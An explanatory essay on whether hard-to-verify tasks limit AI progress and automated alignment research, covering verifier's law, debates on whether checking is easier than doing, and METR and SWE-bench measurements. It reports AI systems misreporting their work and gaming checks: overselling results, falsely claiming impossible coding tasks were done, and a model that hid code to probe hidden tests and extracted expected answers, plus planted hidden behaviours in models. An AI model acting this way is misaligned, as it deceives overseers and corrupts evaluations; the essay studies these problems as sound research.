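# Are Hard-to-Verify Tasks the Real Bottleneck for AI Alignment and Transformative AI?

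## What makes a task hard to verify, and what is the dispute about?

Verifying a piece of work means deciding whether it is correct or good. A computer can verify some work in seconds, by running a program against a set of tests or comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key. No comparable test exists for a business strategy or the choice of a research project. AI systems have improved fastest on tasks that a computer can check, and some researchers conclude that hard-to-verify tasks are the main thing holding AI back. In one version of this claim, such tasks limit transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. In another, they limit the use of AI to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend.

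### How checking enters the training of a model

Developers train a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. During pretraining, the model processes a vast quantity of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the fragment that came next. It does this by minimising the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true continuation. Nobody has to judge the model's predictions, because the correct next fragment is already in the text. But a correct prediction only matches what somebody wrote, and people write a good deal that is false or mediocre.

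In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model receives a problem *x* and produces an attempt *y*, and the attempt gets a reward *r*(*x*, *y*). Training then makes high-reward attempts more likely, so what the model learns depends on where the reward comes from.

Training scores can come from human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a sample of the model's outputs. Ratings cost too much to collect for every attempt, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict how the raters would score an output, and use its predictions as the scores. Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that the reward model approximates the human checker and, in its most common form, bases its score only on the finished output. Errors can therefore enter when the raters misjudge a piece of work and again when the reward model mispredicts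 the raters.

Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards replaces the raters with a program. The program has access to something the model lacks while it works, such as the answer key to a competition problem or a hidden set of tests for a piece of code. Kim calls this privileged information. Without the key, checking the answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as solving it, but with the key a simple comparison is enough. Tests for code are less conclusive than answer keys, since faulty code may pass every test. When a model earns a high score without doing what the score should measure, researchers call this reward hacking.

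The check has to be automatic because training involves so many attempts. If a training run scored a million attempts and a person needed ten minutes for each, the scoring would take about 167,000 hours, or more than eighty years of full-time work, and training would have to wait for the results. A program can score thousands of attempts in parallel and give the same work the same score every time.

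Checks remain useful after training. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes how current systems complete very large programming jobs. The AI first builds a set of tests, then spends a long time improving its solution against them. Greenblatt says this works when good tests are not too hard to write and run, and when a failed test shows what needs fixing. People who receive the finished work also need some reason to rely on it. A missing check can therefore leave a model unskilled or, as a separate problem, leave people unable to tell whether it is skilled.

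### Verifier's law

The best-known statement of the link between checking and progress comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

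1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely, with little noise.
5. The check can rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. A program can immediately check whether a proposed arrangement fits, and the arrangements can be ranked by the size of the outer hexagon. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best, does well on problems like this. Wei thinks the fifth condition, a graded score, is easy to make up for, since averaging a pass-or-fail check over many examples also produces one. He also stresses that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing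 for it. For example, checking unfamiliar code by reading it is tedious, but once somebody has written thorough tests, they can be run on any number of solutions.

Calling this a "law" overstates the evidence, because nobody has measured the proportionality. The supporting evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests of ability) that researchers have proposed. But Wei says that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that a benchmark that failed them would struggle to catch on. The evidence therefore covers AI's success on tasks with good checks and includes few other tasks for comparison. It also doesn't settle whether a model can pick up a skill that nobody trained it on directly.

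Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reaches much the same view through economic history. In *Verifiability*, he writes that someone in the 1980s who wanted to know which jobs computers would take over should have asked which jobs, such as typing and bookkeeping, consisted of steps a programmer could specify. For AI, he would ask which tasks a system can practise. Practice needs an environment that is resettable (the system can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each one). The reset requirement highlights a point that is easy to overlook in Wei's list. An election has a clear result that takes a night to count, but no campaign can rerun the same election with a different slogan.

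For tasks that are hard to verify, Karpathy says models must rely on imitating human examples, which he regards as weaker, or on generalisation, in which a model applies skills it has practised to tasks it has not. He hopes generalisation will work but is not sure it will. Much of the disagreement about hard-to-verify tasks is about how far generalisation can be trusted.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

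A second vocabulary comes from alignment research. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, introduced a scale from crisp to fuzzy tasks in 2024, and a team at the UK's AI Security Institute has since refined it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) defines a crisp task as one that has clear criteria and on which experts reliably agree, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task, such as judging what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may differ about the result.

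Fuzzy tasks can be easy to judge. Almost everyone can recognise a bus in a photograph, even though almost no one could write down rules for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues therefore distinguish hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Their example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. Most physicists accepted it without good evidence until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 changed their minds.

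Hiring more raters reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Write a rater's score as *q* + *b* + *e*, where *q* is the true quality of the work, *b* is a bias that all the raters share, and *e* is a random error that varies between raters. Averaging the scores of *n* raters shrinks the random part in proportion to 1/√*n*, but the average still converges to *q* + *b*. A model that learns from this average gains as much from work that appeals to the shared bias as from better work, so human approval no longer shows that the work is correct.

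Whether a given task is hard to verify can be disputed. Bowkis and colleagues count writing as fuzzy but easy to supervise, since people can give a dependable signal about it. *“Messy” tasks vs. hard-to-verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more doubtful. Its writer had found AI feedback useful on a complex philosophical essay but came to question what that usefulness proved. The post distinguishes offering suggestions that strike the person writing as reasonable from making the essay better at informing its readers. The first is easy to verify because the reaction comes at once, but that reaction may track the second only weakly. On this argument, writing is much harder to supervise when the aim is to leave readers with sounder views than when it is to please the person writing.

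*Benchmarking Real Work*, another LessWrong essay, uses a broader definition. It calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether a clear goal was reached. The narrower definition separates these two problems, which call for different remedies.

### Six ways for a task to be hard to verify

The most obvious obstacle is the amount of work checking takes. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, as Wei notes, though each check may be simple. A developer with enough money can pay for the checking, and tools that lower its price make the task easier to verify. We should therefore expect AI to take over this kind of work sooner than work that is hard to check in other ways.

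Delay is harder to remove by spending money. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Developers can sometimes avoid the wait by using past research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI research agents on completed projects whose results appeared too late to be in the model's training data. This limits the tests to questions that someone has already settled.

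In other fields, people never all agree on the answer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate as examples of domains where people must rely on "just thinking about it". In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he writes that humanity's record of reaching consensus in these domains is much weaker than in ordinary science. More money or time would not obviously help, because people disagree about what would count as a good answer.

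Sometimes a standard exists but the checker cannot apply it. A specialist may find a gap in a long proof that an amateur would miss. With capable AI, the specialist may end up in the amateur's position. Scalable oversight refers to methods that would let people supervise work they could not evaluate unaided. Measuring progress on these methods is hard, as Leike describes in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Researchers need real-world tasks that are too hard for people to evaluate without help but have a known answer, so that they can see whether the help worked. Few tasks have all of these properties.

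A checker who would do well with an honest report can fail with a misleading one. Greenblatt (2026), in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, observes that AI systems oversell their results and play down problems, mostly on harder tasks. He blames the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training, which rewards work for looking successful, and does not think the systems are pursuing a hidden plan. Bowkis and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples, though the rate on ordinary work may be far lower. Running the code exposes a false report like this, but one about the strength of an argument could go undetected for much longer.

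Finally, the decisive test may be too dangerous to run. Giving an untried drug to a patient is the most direct way to learn whether it works, but the patient may die if it fails. Petri dish experiments are safe but may not predict what happens in the body. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes this as a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to get, and argues that alignment research may face a worse trade-off than other AI research.

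Several of these obstacles can affect the same task. A long report on whether a new AI system is safe to release may take a long time to read closely, rest on judgements that experts dispute and contain arguments that few reviewers can follow. If an AI system helped write the report, it may also make the evidence look better than it is.

### Four claims in one

The bottleneck claim is that hard-to-verify tasks are the main limit on transformative AI or on safely automating alignment research. It combines four statements, each of which can be true or false separately.

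1. *Progress is lopsided.* AI is markedly better at checkable tasks than at comparable tasks that are hard to check. Wei and Karpathy both say so, and both speak of a "jagged" pattern of abilities. Few people in the debate deny it, though they differ over the size of the gap and over which tasks fall on which side.

2. *The gap will last.* Skill at judgement will not simply follow from more training on checkable tasks, or from larger models. Bowkis and colleagues lean this way. They attribute the opposite view, that training on an ever broader set of largely checkable tasks will carry over to the rest, to an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A LessWrong experiment, *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, also gives some reason to expect the gap to narrow. Its author set the same research-reproduction task to twelve models spanning three years and found steady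 partial improvement that a pass-or-fail verdict would have hidden. One task is a slender basis for a trend.

3. *The gap slows transformative AI.* The LessWrong writer who puzzled over feedback on essays takes this for granted: evidence that AI could generalise to hard-to-verify tasks would have moved that writer towards very short timelines, that is, towards expecting transformative AI very soon. Greenblatt has already moved towards shorter timelines on the strength of what AI can do on easily checked software tasks. Griffin offers a reason to doubt that fuzzy work holds up AI development for long. Nobody can readily score a research idea on its own, but a good one eventually shows up in better benchmark results.

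4. *The difficulty hurts alignment more than capabilities.* Research on making AI safe suffers more from bad checks than research on making it more able. Bowkis and colleagues hold this firmly and Griffin more tentatively. Carlsmith divides the field, being fairly hopeful about evaluating experimental alignment work and less so about the conceptual part. The most optimistic of them is Leike. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, expects automated alignment research to arrive through gradual improvements to existing models, yet he allows that fuzzy tasks such as research taste, the ability to tell promising research from unpromising, might become the bottleneck.

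The fourth statement does not depend on the third. If Griffin is right that benchmarks and profits give capabilities research the feedback it needs, transformative AI could arrive without much delay while alignment research falls behind. The fourth statement also does not depend entirely on the second, because even if a model acquired excellent judgement, the people responsible for releasing its successor would still need some way to know that the model had acquired it.

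## Is checking work easier than doing it?

Most plans for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors assume that people can recognise good work more easily than they can produce it. If checking takes less effort than doing at every level of quality, a person with a fixed amount of time can judge work that is better than anything they could have produced in that time, and can use those judgements to train or direct a stronger system. This doesn't mean they can check work of any quality, and much of the dispute is about how far beyond their own ability they can check.

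### Problems with quick checks

A person can check a completed Sudoku grid by looking for repeated digits in its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Filling in the grid can require trying and abandoning many digits. The gap between checking and doing is larger for factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply together to make a given number. A computer can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but nobody knows a quick way to factor very large numbers on an ordinary computer.

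NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly. Every instance *x* with the answer "yes" has some evidence *w*, of limited length, that lets a program confirm the answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of *x*. For the question "does this number have a prime factor smaller than 1,000?", the evidence is the factor. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time without any evidence, and every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems with quick checks have no quick solution, but nobody has proved it.

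Alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks people draw too much from this belief. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that computer scientists define NP as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The belief therefore supports only the claim that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy.

Other tasks can take as much work to check as to do, or more. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that understanding someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. The essay and the diet already mentioned take longer to check than to produce. Wei cites Brandolini's law, an informal maxim that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it.

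Formal results depend on how researchers set up the question. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved that finding true statements about a computer program is equivalent to checking proposed ones when the set of possible statements is finite. Roughly speaking, anyone with a checker can then try every statement in turn. This equivalence concerns what a computer can do at all, and ignores how long it would take.

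A quick check also doesn't guarantee that AI will learn the task. Alperen Keles gives the example of factoring in a blog post. The check can reject a wrong list of factors but doesn't show how wrong the list is, so a model that practises factoring can learn little from its mistakes. Two games of chess or two versions of a program are easier to compare than two wrong lists of factors.

### The case that checking is generally easier

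Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, bases his view mainly on ordinary experience. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, he says that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it, and that people can tell whether software is useful to them without being able to write it. He considers these examples relevant to AI because they come from situations where people already delegate work.

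Christiano makes the same claim for physics and computer hardware. Confirming that general relativity explains the known observations is much easier than inventing the theory, and running a new chip shows whether it works. He thinks philosophy papers and ideas about alignment are also easier to evaluate than to produce, particularly when they come with a convincing justification, though he accepts that the evidence there is less objective.

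Leike, then at OpenAI, set out a fuller version of this argument in December 2022 in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers can assess their staff in much less time than the staff spend working. He extends the principle to academic research, including alignment research. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, he argues, a researcher who solved the problem could not convince anybody else, and every AI developer would have to find the solution again.

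This argument shows how bad it would be if the principle failed for alignment, not that the principle holds. Leike also writes that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress. We would expect such disagreement if conceptual work were hard to evaluate.

Leike himself lists exceptions. Writing a signature is easier than telling whether one is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than working out that the encrypted data contains one. Nutritional supplements are also hard to check, because buyers would need laboratory equipment to find out what is in them. He observes that low-quality products often flood such markets.

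### How reliably reviewers judge research

Leike's main evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. As an experiment, its organisers sent some submissions to two separate committees, which agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. That agreement looks impressive given Leike's estimate that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review.

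But committees that decided at random would also agree fairly often, because they reject most papers. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions. Two committees that each picked a quarter of the papers at random would both accept 1/16 of them and both reject 9/16, and so would agree on 62.5%. On that assumption, the real committees got about 39% of the way from chance to perfect agreement:

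(0.77 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.39

The committees split on 23% of submissions, so under the same assumption, each accepted about 11.5% that the other rejected. That is nearly half of the 25% that each accepted. If the second committee had chosen at random, it would have rejected three-quarters of the papers the first accepted. Reviewers can therefore tell better papers from worse ones, but not reliably.

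Leike also reports 94% agreement on papers that committees rated highly enough for a talk or a "spotlight". This is weak evidence if the figure counts the many papers that neither committee rated so highly as agreement, because two committees that each chose a random 3% of papers would also agree about 94% of the time.

Agreement between reviewers does not reveal errors they share. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Other mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. A review may also be unable to settle the main question. In the discussion under his essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth gives the example of a paper on which protein controls inflammation during a type of skull surgery. A reader can look for invented data or misused statistics,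 but a single paper rarely contains enough information to show whether its result is right. Leike limits his claim about NeurIPS to writing a paper that the conference accepts.

### The halting problem

Wentworth's best-known counterexample comes from the theory of computation. Take the property "this program eventually stops". Producing a program with this property is trivial, since a program that prints one word and ends will do. Checking whether an arbitrary program has it is impossible. A lecture slide, University of Washington's *Halting Problem*, gives the standard proof by contradiction:

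1. Suppose that somebody has written a program, testHalt, that takes the code of any program together with some data. It always reports correctly whether that program would stop when run on that data.
2. Write another program, refuteClaim, that takes the code of a program and uses testHalt to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own code. If the result is "yes", refuteClaim runs for ever. If the result is "no", it stops.
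3. Run refuteClaim on its own code. If testHalt returns "yes", refuteClaim runs for ever, and if testHalt returns "no", refuteClaim stops. The result is wrong in both cases, so testHalt cannot exist.

The proof rules out a checker that works for every program, but many programs are still easy to check, such as any program without loops or other ways of repeating itself. Christiano's reply relies on this. He compares the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to measure, but anyone can make a twelve-inch pile, so the person checking can ask for a taller one. Similarly, somebody who wants a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously do so.

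A checker who follows this policy will reject some good work. This does little harm if the producer can supply something equally useful that is easier to check. Leike accepts this drawback. If a model's code depended on a certain number being prime, and the model could give no evidence that it was, he would throw the code away even though the number might be prime. People would then have to use slower code or do the task themselves.

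Asking for evidence removes other counterexamples too. One participant in the discussion suggested semiprimes, which are products of two primes. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone given only the product would have to factor it to check that it is a semiprime. If the producer also supplies the two primes, checking is easy. Similarly, anyone with the right key can confirm that Leike's encrypted file contains a dog.

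### When the producer works to pass the check

Wentworth does not accept the comparison with sand. He argues that checking becomes hard when there is an adversary, because the checker must then cope with any input, including one chosen to mislead them. A careful person knows to send back a pile of 6.0000001 inches because it looks borderline, but a deceptive program looks fine, so the checker has no reason to ask the producer to try again.

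An adversary in this sense need not be malicious, since reward hacking can arise simply because training favours whatever passes the check. How much damage this does depends on how hard it is to produce good work compared with work that only looks good. Christiano thinks that a company trying its hardest to make hardware that people consider useful will usually end up making useful hardware, because convincing fakes are harder to build. This is plausible for chips, which customers can run, but less so for a literature review or a research proposal, where a confident tone takes little effort and a reader may never discover that an argument is missing.

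Leike describes two cases in which the checker is at a serious disadvantage. In the first, someone plants a hidden behaviour in a model by controlling only the random numbers used during training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible could read the training code and miss the flaw. In the second, the code may be too dangerous to run, so reviewers would have to find any hidden fault by reading alone. Leike suggests that rewriting the code from scratch could be easier.

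Christiano's answer is to have AI systems search for flaws and people confirm them. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard because an attacker can hide it anywhere. Confirming a correct report of a hole is much easier, since somebody can demonstrate it by breaking in. Kempe's proof fits this pattern. Finding the mistake took eleven years, but mathematicians could follow Heawood's explanation of it.

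Christiano asked for examples of security holes that are hard to confirm even after they have been pointed out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples, so the lack of known ones proves little. He suggested looking at a contest for deliberately obscure computer code, and added that juries are notoriously unreliable even though lawyers on each side point out the faults in the other's case. Another participant objected that jurors may misunderstand or ignore the legal test, so their verdicts would be poor evidence of whether people can follow a good argument. Christiano answered that people can look for hard cases in fields such as software security, where a successful attack settles the argument. He had looked at some entries from a similar contest, in which programmers hide harmful behaviour in innocent-looking code, and reported that laypeople could recognise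 the tricks fairly quickly once they were pointed out.

Another commenter pointed out a gap in this exchange. One example can prove that a program has a flaw, but proving that it has none means ruling out flaws on every possible input. A supervisor who corrects each flaw that an AI critic reports will eventually get no more reports. How strongly this suggests that no flaws remain depends on how often the critic catches real ones.

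Suppose that 30% of the programs a supervisor receives contain a serious flaw, and that the critic catches 80% of those and raises no false alarms. The chance that a program is flawed after the critic has found nothing is then

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

If the critic catches only 20% of flaws, the chance is about 26%, hardly better than before. If the producer specialises in flaws the critic misses, or the critic keeps quiet on purpose, the supervisor learns almost nothing from the silence.

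In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes a way to estimate how often reviewers catch flaws. Researchers insert a known flaw into a piece of work, then have reviewers check either the original or the altered version, with or without AI help. Inserted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the estimate could be too high.

Christiano and Wentworth also disagree about how reliable a check must be. Christiano thinks a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough to make delegation useful. Wentworth argues that reviewing papers and detecting fraud are easy only because nobody expects reviewers and investigators to catch everything. Wentworth's stricter standard matters more when a single undetected flaw can do more damage.

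### When the checker lacks the producer's skill

Most faulty products involve no deception, but Wentworth thinks buyers still miss their faults. His main example is the portable air conditioner. A single-hose model uses air from the room to carry heat outside, so warm air leaks in to replace it. A two-hose model uses outdoor air instead. Whynter, a manufacturer, describes its single-hose type as less efficient in large or sunny rooms. Wentworth claims buyers would gladly pay for a second hose if they understood the problem.

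He tested the claim by adding a cardboard intake hose to his own unit, and published the results in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022). He had announced in advance that he would measure the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature. He expected the second hose to increase that difference by at least 50%, and probably to double it, while Christiano predicted an increase of 33–43%. The measured increase was 10% with the fan on low and 19% with the fan on high.

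Both of them were wrong, and Wentworth concluded that he had chosen a bad measure. The room was about 13°F (7°C) cooler than outdoors even with the air conditioner off, perhaps because of cooler rooms next door. He then compared each test with that control and found that one hose on the high setting cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses cooled it by 5.1°F, about twice as much. He warned readers to be suspicious of this second analysis because he had not planned it beforehand. He also found similar hoses on sale for about $20, while the whole unit cost $300–500.

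Commenters disputed the conclusions drawn from this. Shops already sell two-hose models, so people who want one can buy one. The single-hose unit had also cooled the room to 66–68°F when it was over 85°F outside, which is enough for most people. Adding a second hose would cost more than the hose itself, because the machine and its packaging would have to be redesigned.

The air conditioner episode partly supports both sides. Checking work can be much easier than doing it and still be too hard for most of the people who have to check it. Two well-informed people misjudged what a simple test would show, and one of them had picked the wrong thing to measure, so checking even a familiar product is harder than it looks. But the test needed only thermometers and some cardboard, and designing a better air conditioner would have taken far more.

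In a later essay, Wentworth argues for the second half of that statement. He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find it worse than it could have been at little extra cost, in ways he had never noticed. By contrast, one commenter reported that researching popular products mostly turned up clever features they had not appreciated. Neither offers a systematic count.

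Replying to a question about P and NP in the essay's comments, Wentworth describes cases in which asking the producer for evidence would not help. A buyer who wants the refrigerator that best serves their long-term values could not evaluate a proof that a certain model was the best, because they could not assess the proof's assumptions about those values. A customer who receives a large piece of code from a contractor could in principle use software to prove that it meets a specification, but Wentworth says that writing an exact specification usually takes at least as much work as writing the code.

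A checker as skilled as the producer can always redo the work and compare the results, but a less skilled checker needs some other help. In one experiment that Leike describes, critiques written by an AI model helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries of texts. The model was no better than people at the task, and the task was not hard for them, so the result is weak evidence about work that is beyond them. The experiment also measured help in finding faults that people recognise as faults, whereas Wentworth's buyers do not know which qualities to look for. He doubts that repeated experience will teach them, since people correct only the problems they notice, and owners of single-hose air conditioners mostly do not notice theirs.

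## How far ahead is AI on checkable tasks, and why?

Wei and Karpathy rely mostly on examples to show that AI does best where a program can check the work. Other researchers have tried to measure the lead, some by comparing AI's results on checkable projects with its results on other tasks, and others by comparing automatic test results with human reviews of the same work. Both methods show a gap, but its size depends on which tasks are chosen, who judges them and, with recent models, how the scoring treats cheating.

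### Measuring tasks in human hours

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, which proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

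*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

*h* is the time horizon, the task length *t* at which the chance of success is one half, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A ten-hour horizon means that the model has a 50% chance of success on the kinds of task in METR's collection that take a person ten hours. It does not mean that the model runs for ten hours, or that it can do half of everything a person does in that time. Greenblatt points out that the 50% reflects differences between tasks more than luck, since a model tends to succeed at some tasks of a given length and fail at others. Measured on the tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

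In June 2026 the method ran into trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

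| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

The results differ so much partly because only a few tasks are long enough to distinguish a horizon of ten hours from one of a hundred, and the model cheated on several of them. Leaving those attempts out removes the most informative data. Counting them as failures assumes the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for answers it got by cheating. METR considers none of the figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the longer trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

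### Software projects that take people months

In an April 2026 post, Greenblatt describes two much larger software projects that he thinks would each take people 3 to 30 years of work, and whose results are easy and cheap to check. He spent one or two hours writing guidance on goals, metrics and tools, then left most of the work to AI agents coordinated by software he had written. He estimates that they completed 3 to 12 months of useful work. That is at most a third of either project, even if each would take people only 3 years.

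One of the resulting programs beat or nearly beat a large commercial product in some respects but lagged behind it in others, and it had bugs and missing features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. Both had low-quality code. Greenblatt had to remind the agents which metrics mattered and push them to continue, because they tended to stop before attempting difficult improvements.

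From these runs and others, Greenblatt estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of about four. For a model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks, a factor of four would mean a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, on the easily checked tasks, while a factor of 20 would mean five working weeks. Greenblatt thinks a factor well over 100 is also plausible.

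These are one researcher's estimates. He has not named the two projects, so others cannot repeat the runs, and nobody timed a human team on them. Such estimates can differ widely even when the work is public. One of the examples that changed Greenblatt's mind was a C compiler that Claude wrote almost unaided. He estimates that it would have taken roughly a year of human work. A commenter on his post was confident only that it replaced more than a month of work, and cited a critique reporting that the compiler was far slower than an ordinary one. Greenblatt answered that its makers had never claimed it matched ordinary compilers.

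A public benchmark offers better evidence that AI can now do some very long tasks. In *MirrorCode*, which the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. The new program must reproduce the original's output exactly on a set of tests, some of which the model never sees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a set of biology tools with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Its best attempts passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

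The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, though every model failed on the most complex programs. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes the benchmark's developers, who say that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs. The models may have seen the original code during pretraining, but Epoch AI responds that the models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on some they did seem to remember.

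However, MirrorCode doesn't confirm the factor of 20. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critical LessWrong post, a METR researcher wrote that MirrorCode's tasks had turned out to be unlike those in METR's collection. Rebuilding a program also comes with an unusually good check, because the original program shows the correct output.

### When the tests pass but a reviewer objects

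Few software projects have such a complete check. In METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the original developers' tests, which it never saw, 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and judged that none was good enough to add to the project without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one did not do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the original tasks had taken. The estimate is rough because the reviewers were not the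 projects' developers. Both projects also have unusually strict standards for documentation and style, and METR used a basic setup that did not get the most out of the model.

In March 2026 METR published a larger study using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests that score each solution. Four developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models to 95 of the problems, along with 47 of the original human solutions. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each solution. They would have accepted only 68% of the human solutions, although the projects had accepted all of them years before.

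METR therefore measured the AI models against the human solutions. If reviewers would accept 34% of a model's solutions, for example, METR gives it a score of 50%, because that is half the 68% rate for human solutions. Even after this adjustment, the automatic tests gave scores about 24 percentage points higher than the reviewers did. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some of the objections concerned style, but reviewers also found solutions that did not fix the problem or that broke other code.

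The gap can't come from a difference in task difficulty, because the tests and the reviewers evaluated the same solutions. Coding problems that look fully checkable evidently include requirements the tests don't check. But the study doesn't show that AI can't meet them, because each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can revise a solution after a reviewer objects. METR also expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

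The tests can also be poor when an AI writes them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied fixes by AI agents and humans that were meant to improve software performance, which a program can measure directly. Projects accepted 41% of the agents' fixes and 80% of the human ones. Only one in nine agent fixes came with a performance test. In 17 of 28 accepted fixes that included tests, the tests also passed on the unfixed code, so passing them was no evidence that the fix had worked.

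Some results are more favorable to AI. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 37,623 code changes by five commercial agents with similar changes by people. Developers later reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, although the results varied by company. Agent code was also less likely to contain patterns that suggest a security weakness. Reversals reflect only faults that somebody noticed, and people may give agents simpler work in ways the matching did not capture. Still, code that a reviewer objects to will not necessarily cause trouble later.

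### Newer models and everyday work

In November 2026 METR published further measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), having added longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task they could complete was doubling every 3.6 months.

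The models did worse when METR asked for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That second result depends on whose scores serve as the standard, which is hard to settle in a field where experts disagree.

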